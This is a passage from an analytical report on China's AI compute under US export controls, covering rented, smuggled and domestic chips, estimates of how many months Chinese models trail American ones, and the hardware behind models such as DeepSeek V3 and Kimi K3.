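Rented chips are the largest channel in ChinaTalk's count and have the poorest data. Zakaria listed the clusters that Chinese companies have built or reserved abroad and estimated a range of sizes for each. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. He made similar estimates for data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, using tender documents and press reports, and then scaled up the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. A simulation gave a median estimate of 1,026,000 H100e.

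The essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* only tries to set bounds. American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100e. After setting aside what American AI labs rent, the essay concludes that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper bound is hardly realistic, since the cloud companies also serve customers in the rest of the world and need chips for their own products. The lower bound is close to the low end of ChinaTalk's range.

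Nobody knows how much computing power Chinese companies rent from cloud providers, because nobody has had to report it. Zakaria asked the four major American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would tell him. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but no such requirement was in force when he wrote. Smaller cloud companies are even harder to track, and a Chinese customer can rent from them through a subsidiary. When BIS announced its remote-access rule in November 2026, it gave no figure for the compute involved, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). The rule may lead to one, since data centres with large Chinese customers now have to apply for licences.

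Chinese developers can probably use this compute for large training runs. Zakaria doubts it because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but such delays matter between the chips of one cluster, and a developer can send its training data to the cluster beforehand. Fortune (2025) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models on Nvidia chips there and take them home. A commenter on Zakaria's article suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle.

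If these chips can be used for training, the November rule threatens more than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's total. A ban on renting would also disproportionately affect the best chips, because the clusters in Southeast Asia contain newer Nvidia chips than China can legally import.

### Domestic production

Huawei's Ascend chips make up more than three quarters of the 904,000 H100e that ChinaTalk attributes to Chinese designers. At least nine other companies account for the remaining 204,000 or so. The largest of these is T-Head, the chip arm of the online retailer Alibaba, with about 70,500. Company reports make Chinese-designed chips easier to count than smuggled or rented ones, but their real performance is less certain.

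Many of these domestic chips contain foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processors that TSMC had made in Taiwan and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the December 2024 controls, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. Much of China's apparent self-sufficiency in 2025 therefore depended on foreign parts that it bought before the rules tightened or obtained despite them.

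Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, almost twice as many as in 2025. Half would be a new model, the 950PR, which uses slower memory instead of HBM. Huawei designed it for the first stage of answering a request, when the chip processes the user's text and does a lot of calculation for each piece of data it fetches. Another 430,000 would be 910Cs using the last of the stockpile and some smuggled memory. About 80,000 more would use smuggled HBM, leaving only about 240,000 with HBM made in China.

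These chips total 880,000 H100e. Nvidia should produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, totaling 23 million H100e, so Huawei will add less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is on average nearly seven times as powerful. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the figure is only 6%. Huawei's disadvantage may be larger than this, because its software is less mature and gets less out of each chip.

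The Institute for Progress has an even lower estimate. It expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, according to the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. A B300 equals about 2.5 H100e, so even the high end is less than half of Epoch AI's figure.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by SemiAnalysis in September 2025, identified memory as the bottleneck. Epoch AI estimates the size of the constraint by calculating what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and 2.7 times as much computing speed per gigabyte. Multiplying the two gives a gap in total computing power of almost 200 times.

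SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's main memory maker, to increase the capacity it devotes to HBM from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. That would cut Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in memory to 11 times. But Nvidia's chips are improving too, and by then they should have 9 times as much speed per gigabyte as Huawei's, so the overall gap would still be about 100 times. Huawei would make around 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei could smuggle ten times its domestic supply of HBM that year, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

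Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read their memory, which often limits how fast a model runs. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, the total memory bandwidth of the chips it produces would be 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is an example of how this output becomes working compute. Builders began clearing land in October 2023, and the first building started operating in June 2025 with 19,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which relies largely on satellite images, found that two more buildings had raised this to 81,000 by August 2026. The computing equipment draws about 170 megawatts, and the site has cost an estimated $6.4 billion. It has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics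 of AI*. It also has less computing power than the first Colossus, where xAI had 100,000 Nvidia chips running in 2024. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028.

### Why the headline totals differ

Published figures for China's share of the world's compute range from 5% to about 14%, mostly because they count different things.

| Figure | Period | Smuggled chips | Rented chips abroad | Chinese-made chips |
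|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 5% (Epoch AI, ownership) | To end of 2025 | No | No | Huawei only |
| About 10% (Epoch AI, imports) | Since 2022 | Those that customs records capture | No | Yes |
| 2.8 million H100e, or 14% (ChinaTalk) | To about end of 2025 | Yes | Yes | Huawei and nine or more others |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest figure for Chinese computing power, counting Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland Chinese customers bought openly. The five largest American cloud and internet companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone owns the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, several times as much as all Chinese companies together.

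Epoch AI's figure of 10%, published in October 2026, is based on where chips are located, regardless of who owns them. Almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, so customs records can show which countries they go to next. According to a Taiwanese news report on the data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. The 10% figure is lower because many of China's chips are weaker models such as the H20 and the Ascend.

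The three figures are compatible. Just over 5% of 20 million is a little more than 1 million H100e. Adding the smaller Chinese chip designers and Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled H100e brings the total to about 1.9 million, or nearly 10%. Adding ChinaTalk's roughly 1 million rented H100e brings it to almost 15%. The sums agree partly because ChinaTalk took much of its data on legal and Huawei chips from Epoch AI.

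Another reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) If this figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100e, not far below the 1.8 million total for ChinaTalk's three channels inside China.

The broadest count is the most relevant to what Chinese developers can train, since a rented chip trains a model as well as an owned one. The ownership figure is more useful for estimating what they would keep if Washington closed the rental market. Using the 5% to show how little compute China has leaves out nearly two thirds of what its developers can probably use.

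### A growing stock and a shrinking share

China's compute is growing quickly. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is larger than its output in 2024 and 2025 combined. But the rest of the world is adding chips faster. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a country has to increase its purchases at that rate to keep its share of new chips.

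The share of all chips that Chinese companies own has been falling, according to Epoch AI, and was just over 5% at the end of 2025. It will probably fall further, because Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's alone, before counting the chips that Google, Amazon and AMD add. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, as 何 reports, compared with 72% for the whole period since 2022. Rhodium Group estimates that installed American compute is about six times the compute available to Chinese firms, and that this ratio would double in 2027 under strict enforcement.

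The decline in China's share of computing power is what one would expect if the controls were working, but they are not the only possible cause. American companies have increased their spending enormously, which would have reduced China's share even if Chinese companies could have bought every chip they could afford. Beijing's resistance to the H20 and H200 also reduced it. The decline shows that the gap in compute is widening, but not how much the controls contributed.

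### From a national total to one training run

No single Chinese laboratory can use all 2.8 million H100e, because the chips belong to many competing companies that also need them for other work. If 70% of the total runs models for users, in line with Heim and Huang's estimate of 60–80%, about 840,000 H100e are left for training and research. Ten developers sharing these equally would have 84,000 each, about the size of Horinger. The actual split is very unequal, and a startup such as Moonshot presumably gets much less than ByteDance or Alibaba.

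Much of a developer's computing power is also difficult to combine. Ascend and Nvidia chips need different software, and when a training run mixes fast and slow chips, the slow ones tend to hold it back. Chips as far apart as Johor and Inner Mongolia can hardly be used together to train one model. Some smuggled chips are sold in small lots. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, enough for experiments but far too few for a frontier cluster. Nvidia will not service smuggled chips, so a large cluster of them is harder to keep running.

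American computing power is also divided among companies. By Epoch AI's median estimate, all the smuggled compute in China at the end of 2025 was about as much as xAI alone had. That comparison is more useful for judging a Chinese laboratory's position than the sixfold national ratio, because a developer competes with the compute its rivals can put into one model. A small part of a country's chips can also be enough to train a model. DeepSeek used about 2,000 chips for the final training run of V3, less than 2% of the H800s that Chinese customers had bought.

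## How far behind American models are Chinese ones?

In 2026 the best Chinese models were about 4 to 8 months behind the best American ones on broad tests of capability. Published estimates vary more widely. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of a CNAS report, gives 3 to 12 months, and some comparisons put the two countries almost level. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people measure and how they convert it into months.

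### How to calculate a gap in months

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), distinguishes two meanings of the gap. The backward-looking gap is the time since American models first reached the best Chinese model's current score. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to reach today's best American score. In July 2026, scaling01 put the backward-looking gap at around five months but estimated that China would take nine to eleven months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April. Most published estimates are backward-looking because the forward-looking gap depends on a forecast.

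Either calculation needs a scale on which old and new models can be compared. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model, choosing the values that best predict the models' scores. Models therefore don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, and a good score on a hard benchmark counts for more. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, fixed at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

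In Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, Kimi K3 has a score of 157.33. Moonshot announced it on 16 July. No American model has exactly that score, but two come close:

- GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, scored 156.22.
- GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, scored 158.55.

The lag is 133 days, or 4.4 months, if counted from GPT-5.4 Pro, the first American model to pass K3's score of 157.33. This slightly underestimates the lag, since American developers presumably reached that score a little before they released a model that exceeded it. Counting from GPT-5.3 Codex gives 161 days, or 5.3 months, which slightly overestimates it.

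A trend line avoids having to choose between neighbouring models. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the American frontier has risen by about 14 points a year. A straight line fitted to it reaches K3's score of 157.33 around 10 February, which puts K3 5.1 months behind. In July, scaling01 also fitted a line to the Chinese models and found a gap of 6.1 months between the two lines, using a preliminary and lower score for K3. Trend lines depend less on when individual models happen to be released, but they can hide a real change of pace.

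The uncertainty in K3's score matters more than the choice of method. The score's 90% interval runs from 154.74 to 159.70. The American trend line passed those two values in early December and mid-April, so K3 could be three to seven months behind, even if the trend line is exactly right.

Some people give the gap in points instead. When K3 came out, it scored about five points below Claude Fable 5, then the highest-scoring American model. A new, higher-scoring American model widens the gap in points immediately, but it doesn't change K3's backward-looking gap in months, because the date American models passed K3's score is already fixed.

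### Measurements of general capability

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has been American. Over that period, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The average only covers data up to December 2025, so it leaves out the strong Chinese models of 2026.

The US government measures the gap itself through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which, like BIS, is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of GPT-5. The test covered nine benchmarks in five equally weighted domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

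CAISI also uses item response theory, in a simpler form. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI rescales the results so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day earlier, scored 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

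One might suspect a department that writes the export controls of exaggerating their success. But the ECI gives nearly the same result for this model, 8.5 months behind GPT-5. A better reason for caution is that V4 Pro was probably not the best Chinese model. Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 four days earlier, and on the ECI that model was only 5.0 months behind. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, which is a narrower claim. (CAISI's trend lines for the two countries were also roughly eight months apart.)

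Two months later the official estimate was lower. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months.

### Measurements of hacking ability

Governments have measured cyber capabilities most closely, because a model that can break into networks is dangerous. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. It puts open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

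The gap depended on the length of the task. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months before it. AISI also let the models attack a simulated corporate network, a 32-step exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such exercises. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

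The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it "significantly below" the leading models. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, although it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

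The widely quoted figure of six months is based on this assessment, but the institutes did not give that figure themselves. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations gave it in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview with Froman (2026), where he also estimated that China was 6 to 8 months behind overall. Six months is plausible, but K3's overall cyber score comes from the Chrome test alone, so its margin of error is larger than for other models.

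### Votes and percentages

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index contains the best-known evidence for near-parity. It uses a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Claude Opus 4.6 led in March 2026 with 1,503 points, 2.7% ahead of ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

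The gap of about 40 points implies that voters would prefer Claude about 56% of the time. The percentage gap means very little, because these ratings work like chess ratings, where only the difference between two players matters. If the leaderboard added 1,000 points to every model, its predictions would stay the same, but the percentage gap would shrink to 1.6%.

In Stanford's earlier comparison, for February 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was only 0.4% behind OpenAI's o1, or about six points, which is close to an even split of the votes. By this measure the American lead had grown a year later, which makes the claim of convergence look even odder. The comparison may be unfair to China, since the earlier date came just after its most successful release.

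The main new measurement for autumn 2026 comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, which also reports the gap as a percentage. It put the gap at 9% in May and a record low of 6% in June, compared with an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. The same article quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who thinks China is two to three months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a future gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

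The fall from 15% to 3% is large enough to take seriously, but it doesn't show how many months behind Chinese models are. Percentage gaps also tend to shrink as both sides approach the maximum score. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 solved 98.6% of the problems in a mathematics contest and GPT-5.5 solved all of them. No American model, however capable, could lead GLM-5.2 by more than 1.4 points on that test.

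### Why the measurements disagree

The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. V4 Pro was about level with two-month-old American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, but eight months behind on CAISI's. Independent indexes also differ. scaling01 calculated that K3 was about 1.5 months behind on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and about five months behind on the ECI. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, at which K3 is strong. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

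Developers also choose which benchmark results to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cybersecurity or how well the model handles very long documents.

Some critics suspect that Chinese developers tune their models to public tests. A developer who knows what a test looks like can train on similar questions, and distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) may also raise scores. CAISI keeps one of its software tests, PortBench, private. Models have to rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, a far bigger difference than on the public mathematics tests.

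Besides tuning, the difficulty of the tests could explain this. PortBench is a long and difficult job, whereas the mathematics tests have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has much the same pattern of results as the Chinese ones, scoring 41% on PortBench and 90% or more on the three mathematics tests. Weaker models from any country probably come closest to the best ones on easy tests. That would also explain why preference votes show such a small gap, since most everyday questions don't need the best model.

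Estimates of the gap also disagree because they are made on different dates. A backward-looking gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model is released, then drops. On 15 July 2026 the highest-scoring Chinese model on the ECI was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and the gap was 7.1 months. The next day Moonshot announced K3, and the gap fell to 4.4 months. No Chinese model had passed K3 by 1 September, so the gap had grown to 5.9 months. Measuring only just after such a release makes the gap look smaller than it usually is.

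The gap between open and closed models is a poor measure of the gap between Chinese and American ones. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on the ECI since January 2026. People often quote this as the Chinese gap because the leading open models are mostly Chinese. But some Chinese models are closed too. Alibaba did not publish the weights of Qwen 3.6 Plus, which was the highest-scoring Chinese model for a week in spring 2026.

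The same comparison gives an average gap of eight points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the usual pace of 14 points a year. The lag is four months instead because the American frontier rose much faster than usual over the winter, by more than 11 points between October 2025 and late April 2026.

Finally, American companies have models that they haven't released. Froman says these include the leading companies' most advanced models, and scaling01 argues that nobody would talk about China catching up if they were public. Counting them would certainly widen the gap in points, but it would change the backward-looking gap in months much less. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. If that version was already better than K3, counting from that date would make K3 4.7 months late instead of 4.4. K3 must also have existed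 inside Moonshot for some time before its release, so the effect on the gap in months depends on the difference between the two countries' internal delays. scaling01 guesses that American companies' more thorough safety testing adds about a month.

### Has the gap narrowed since 2023?

Each model in the table had the highest ECI score of any Chinese model when it came out. The gap is how many months earlier an American model first matched or exceeded that score. The last column compares the Chinese model with the best American model available on its release date.

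| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Gap in months | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 117.0 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | 13.8 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 3.4 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

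The 1.1-month estimate of R1's lag is probably too low, because R1 scored well below o1. Counting from o1-mini, the last record-setting American model that R1 outscored, gives 4.3 months, which is closer to Epoch AI's published minimum of four.

Measured in months, the gap narrowed between early 2024 and the start of 2025, and has since moved up and down without a clear direction. The last three rows suggest that it narrowed again after November 2025, and the British cyber tests and CAISI's two evaluations also suggest a narrowing. However, the uncertainty in a single score is equivalent to about two months in either direction, almost as much as the drop from 6.7 to 4.4 months. Similar results from several models are better evidence than a result from one, but many of the scores come from the same benchmarks, so their errors are related.

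The gap has not narrowed when measured in points. DeepSeek-V2 trailed American models by almost 14 months but only three points, because those models were then improving by only about six points a year. K3 trailed by less than five months but about five points. Months are more useful for judging how long an American lead lasts, while points are closer to what a user would notice when choosing between models at a given time.

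It is fairly certain that Chinese models were three to eight months behind American ones on broad tests in mid-2026, and that the gap was smaller than in early 2024. It is much less certain whether the gap has changed since the beginning of 2025. The ECI data best fit a roughly constant gap, with some narrowing in cyber capabilities. The Bloomberg Intelligence figures suggest that the gap narrowed faster in autumn 2026, but this needs support from tests hard enough to separate the best models.

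A constant gap in months is consistent with the failure, delayed-effect and later-investment explanations. Even a narrowing gap would not prove that the controls had no effect, because the gap might have narrowed faster without them.

Keeping the gap constant was still an achievement. The American frontier has risen more than twice as fast since September 2024 as it did before, so Chinese progress had to speed up by about as much to stay the same number of months behind.

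## Which chips were the leading Chinese models trained on, and when were they obtained?

Of the leading Chinese models, only DeepSeek V3 has a well-documented hardware history. DeepSeek trained it on chips that were legal when it bought them but that the US banned soon afterwards. The evidence is thinner for more recent models, and accounts of Kimi K3's hardware conflict.

Chip purchase dates can help separate the three explanations. If a developer trained its model on chips it bought before a rule, the rule has not yet had time to affect that developer. If it used chips that the rule should have kept from it, the rule failed in that case, either through a gap in its wording or through evasion. The later-investment explanation is harder to test, since a list of chips doesn't show what a company would have bought without controls.

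### DeepSeek V3 and R1

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips. The main training run processed 14.8 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, or 3.7 days on the cluster, so the main run lasted about 54 days.

These figures are plausible. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Each chip must then have performed about 340 trillion operations a second, which is 35% of the H800's peak speed for 16-bit numbers and normal for a large run. The calculation can't show that the chips were H800s, though, because the H100 has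 the same peak speed.

V3's design is better evidence of the chip type. The H800's main weakness is its slow links between chips, and DeepSeek wrote software to move data across them efficiently while the chips were calculating. The analyst Ben Thompson, whom CSIS cites, argued that many of DeepSeek's improvements are ideal for chips with limited links. A company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to make them. CSIS takes this as a strong sign that DeepSeek has many H800s, though it may have other chips too. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) repeats the figure of 2,048, but this adds little evidence because the paper also comes from DeepSeek.

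DeepSeek's technical report doesn't give a purchase date, but a legal purchase must have happened between the October 2022 and October 2023 rules. Some of the earlier research and experiments may have run on High-Flyer's older cluster of at least 10,000 A100s.

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Some Chinese media reported that the further training that turned V3 into R1 used H100s, which Nvidia has never been able to sell legally in China. CSIS reports that SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, counted at least 30,000 H20s at DeepSeek and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. If an A100 counts as 0.32 H100e and an H20 as 0.15, the total is about 27,700 H100e, and the H100s make up just over a third of it. Even if these counts are right, the legal chips alone had more than eight times the computing power of V3's cluster.

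V3 and R1 therefore fit the delayed-effect explanation, but only because BIS had set the 2022 threshold badly. CSIS notes that the A800 and H800 were so close to the A100 and H100 that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while Nvidia could sell them.

### Tencent's Hunyuan-Large

Tencent released Hunyuan-Large in early November 2024 and said in the accompanying documentation that it had trained the model on H20s, which were legal at the time. Nvidia introduced the H20 after the October 2023 rule, so Tencent took less than 13 months from buying the chips to releasing the model, slightly less than the usual 14 to 22.

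Gupta and colleagues checked the claim against the training code. The code uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, which rules out AMD, and a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, which rules out older chips. It also turns on a feature for fast transfers between servers that Nvidia reserves for its data-centre chips. That leaves the H20, but also the A100 and H100, and nothing in the code shows which of them was used.

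Tencent probably owned the chips it used. Gupta and colleagues found no American cloud company that rented out H20s, and none of four large Chinese ones did either. The code also contains detailed network settings that cloud customers can rarely change.

Tencent has been open about using restricted chips in other work. It acknowledged running experiments for an image model on A100s, and researchers who worked on a video-game model it had announced reported using eight H100s. Eight chips fill one server, so this doesn't indicate a large illegal cluster. These disclosures make Tencent's statement about the H20 slightly more credible, since the company was not hiding every restricted chip.

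Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software can defeat controls on hardware. They put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but by Nvidia's specifications its peak speed is only about 15% of the H100's. A company can compensate by buying more chips. At the same efficiency, DeepSeek-V3's final training run would have taken about 13,700 H20s instead of 2,048 H800s. Chinese customers eventually bought almost 1.5 million H20s, so 13,700 was within reach of a company as large as Tencent.

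Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s, which didn't exist before the October 2023 rule, so chips stockpiled before the rule don't explain the model. Hunyuan-Large therefore supports the view that the policy failed because its threshold left a usable chip legally on sale. The rule still made training more expensive, since Tencent needed several times as many H20s as it would have needed H100s.

### DeepSeek V4

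DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026. People often associate it with Huawei's Ascend chips, based on evidence about what people did with the model after DeepSeek trained it.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes one such project, in which researchers further trained the published V4 models on a large Ascend system, adjusting all of their parameters. Part of the work trained V4-Flash, a smaller version, on documents about operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. Each step of training begins by running the model, so Ascend chips can evidently run V4 as well as train it further.

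None of this shows which chips DeepSeek used for the original training run, because anyone can adapt a model to other hardware once its developer publishes the weights. The xyzlabs article *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* quotes a Chinese developer who compared such projects to building a house elsewhere and using Chinese chips to decorate it.

DeepSeek could have trained V4 without buying any new restricted chips. Given the usual lag between buying chips and releasing a model, it would have ordered the hardware between June 2024 and February 2025, when the H20 was still legal. If SemiAnalysis counted correctly, the company already had about 13 times the computing power of V3's cluster by early 2025. It may equally have used smuggled, rented or Chinese chips. Without better evidence about the original training run, V4's hardware history doesn't favour any of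 the three explanations.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. It has not disclosed the type or number of chips it used for the main training run, the chip-hours or the number of tokens, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In 2025, Moonshot disclosed more about Kimi K2, which it trained on H800s (InfoQ, 2025).

Six days after the announcement of K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300s, which belong to Nvidia's banned Blackwell generation, and of using more GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". His statement about the chips, as quoted in *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), does not name K3, although the article's headline does. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, but presented no evidence for this (Chow,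 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

If the chip accusation is true, buying the servers broke American rules, but renting chips in Thailand was generally legal until November 2026. A person familiar with Moonshot told Bloomberg that the company could get Blackwells through Southeast Asia but would not say whether it bought or rented them.

Bloomberg, however, found that Moonshot had trained K3 on a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, one of its largest investors, according to The Next Web. Several people said the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the arrangement or name the chips.

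The cluster's location is also unclear. Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3* describes H200s as available in China in limited quantities, but the ten companies that Washington had cleared to buy them had not bought any by mid-May 2026. K3 came out two months later, so chips imported after mid-May would have arrived too late to do much of the training. If the cluster consisted of H200s, they were probably in a data centre abroad or had entered China illegally.

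A third view, from the article on 华尔街见闻, is that Moonshot had access to several thousand chips equivalent to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800, H20 and H200, but could not use the newest Blackwell systems on a large scale. This is a guess based on the general situation of Chinese developers.

Moonshot could realistically have trained K3 on H200s, H800s or GB300s, so estimates of the computing power required can't establish which it used. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, 2.8 times as many as V3, so training on a trillion tokens would take about 507,000 H800-hours at V3's efficiency. If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as V3, the training would take about a month on 20,000 H200s, which have the same peak speed as H800s. It would take about four months on 5,000 H800s or 2,000 GB300s. Moonshot may also have used more than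 one type of chip at different stages.

Moonshot AI's own publications show that it had access to a range of hardware for testing, but this is weak evidence about which chips it used for training. *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the model's weights, mentions a test run on H20s instead of the standard H100s. The company's release page describes another test on Hopper chips and on chips from an unnamed "alternative vendor".

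In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarised financing documents that Bloomberg had seen. They describe a deal for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with B300s, another Blackwell chip, in Qingyang, in western China. The servers' owner, a Beijing company that describes itself as a drone distributor, had bought the servers from a firm that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked about the documents, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot.

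The documents have little bearing on K3, because they date the deal to August, after K3's release. The deal would cover 256 chips at the usual eight per server, or about 640 H100e, which is 3% of the reported Alibaba cluster. The owner also used the contract as security for a loan, which gave it a reason to claim a well-known customer. Even so, the documents suggest that banned chips were reaching China through companies with no obvious connection to AI.

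Nvidia released both the H200 and the GB300 after the October 2023 rule. If Moonshot trained K3 on either, it got access to them through a third country or smuggling, not from old stock. K3 would then support the failure explanation, even if every rental was legal. The delayed-effect explanation would fit only if Moonshot mostly used H800s again, or chips it could legally buy until April 2025. Two separate reports of newer chips make that less likely, but neither is documented well enough to rule it out.

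### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

Meituan released LongCat-2.0 on 30 June 2026. It described the model as the first with more than a trillion parameters to be trained and run entirely on Chinese chips, using a cluster of 50,000, according to The Standard's *Chinas Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Unnamed insiders had already made the claim in April, when Meituan opened a preview for testing (GMT8 Press, *Meituan's trillion-level parameter large model open testing*, 2026).

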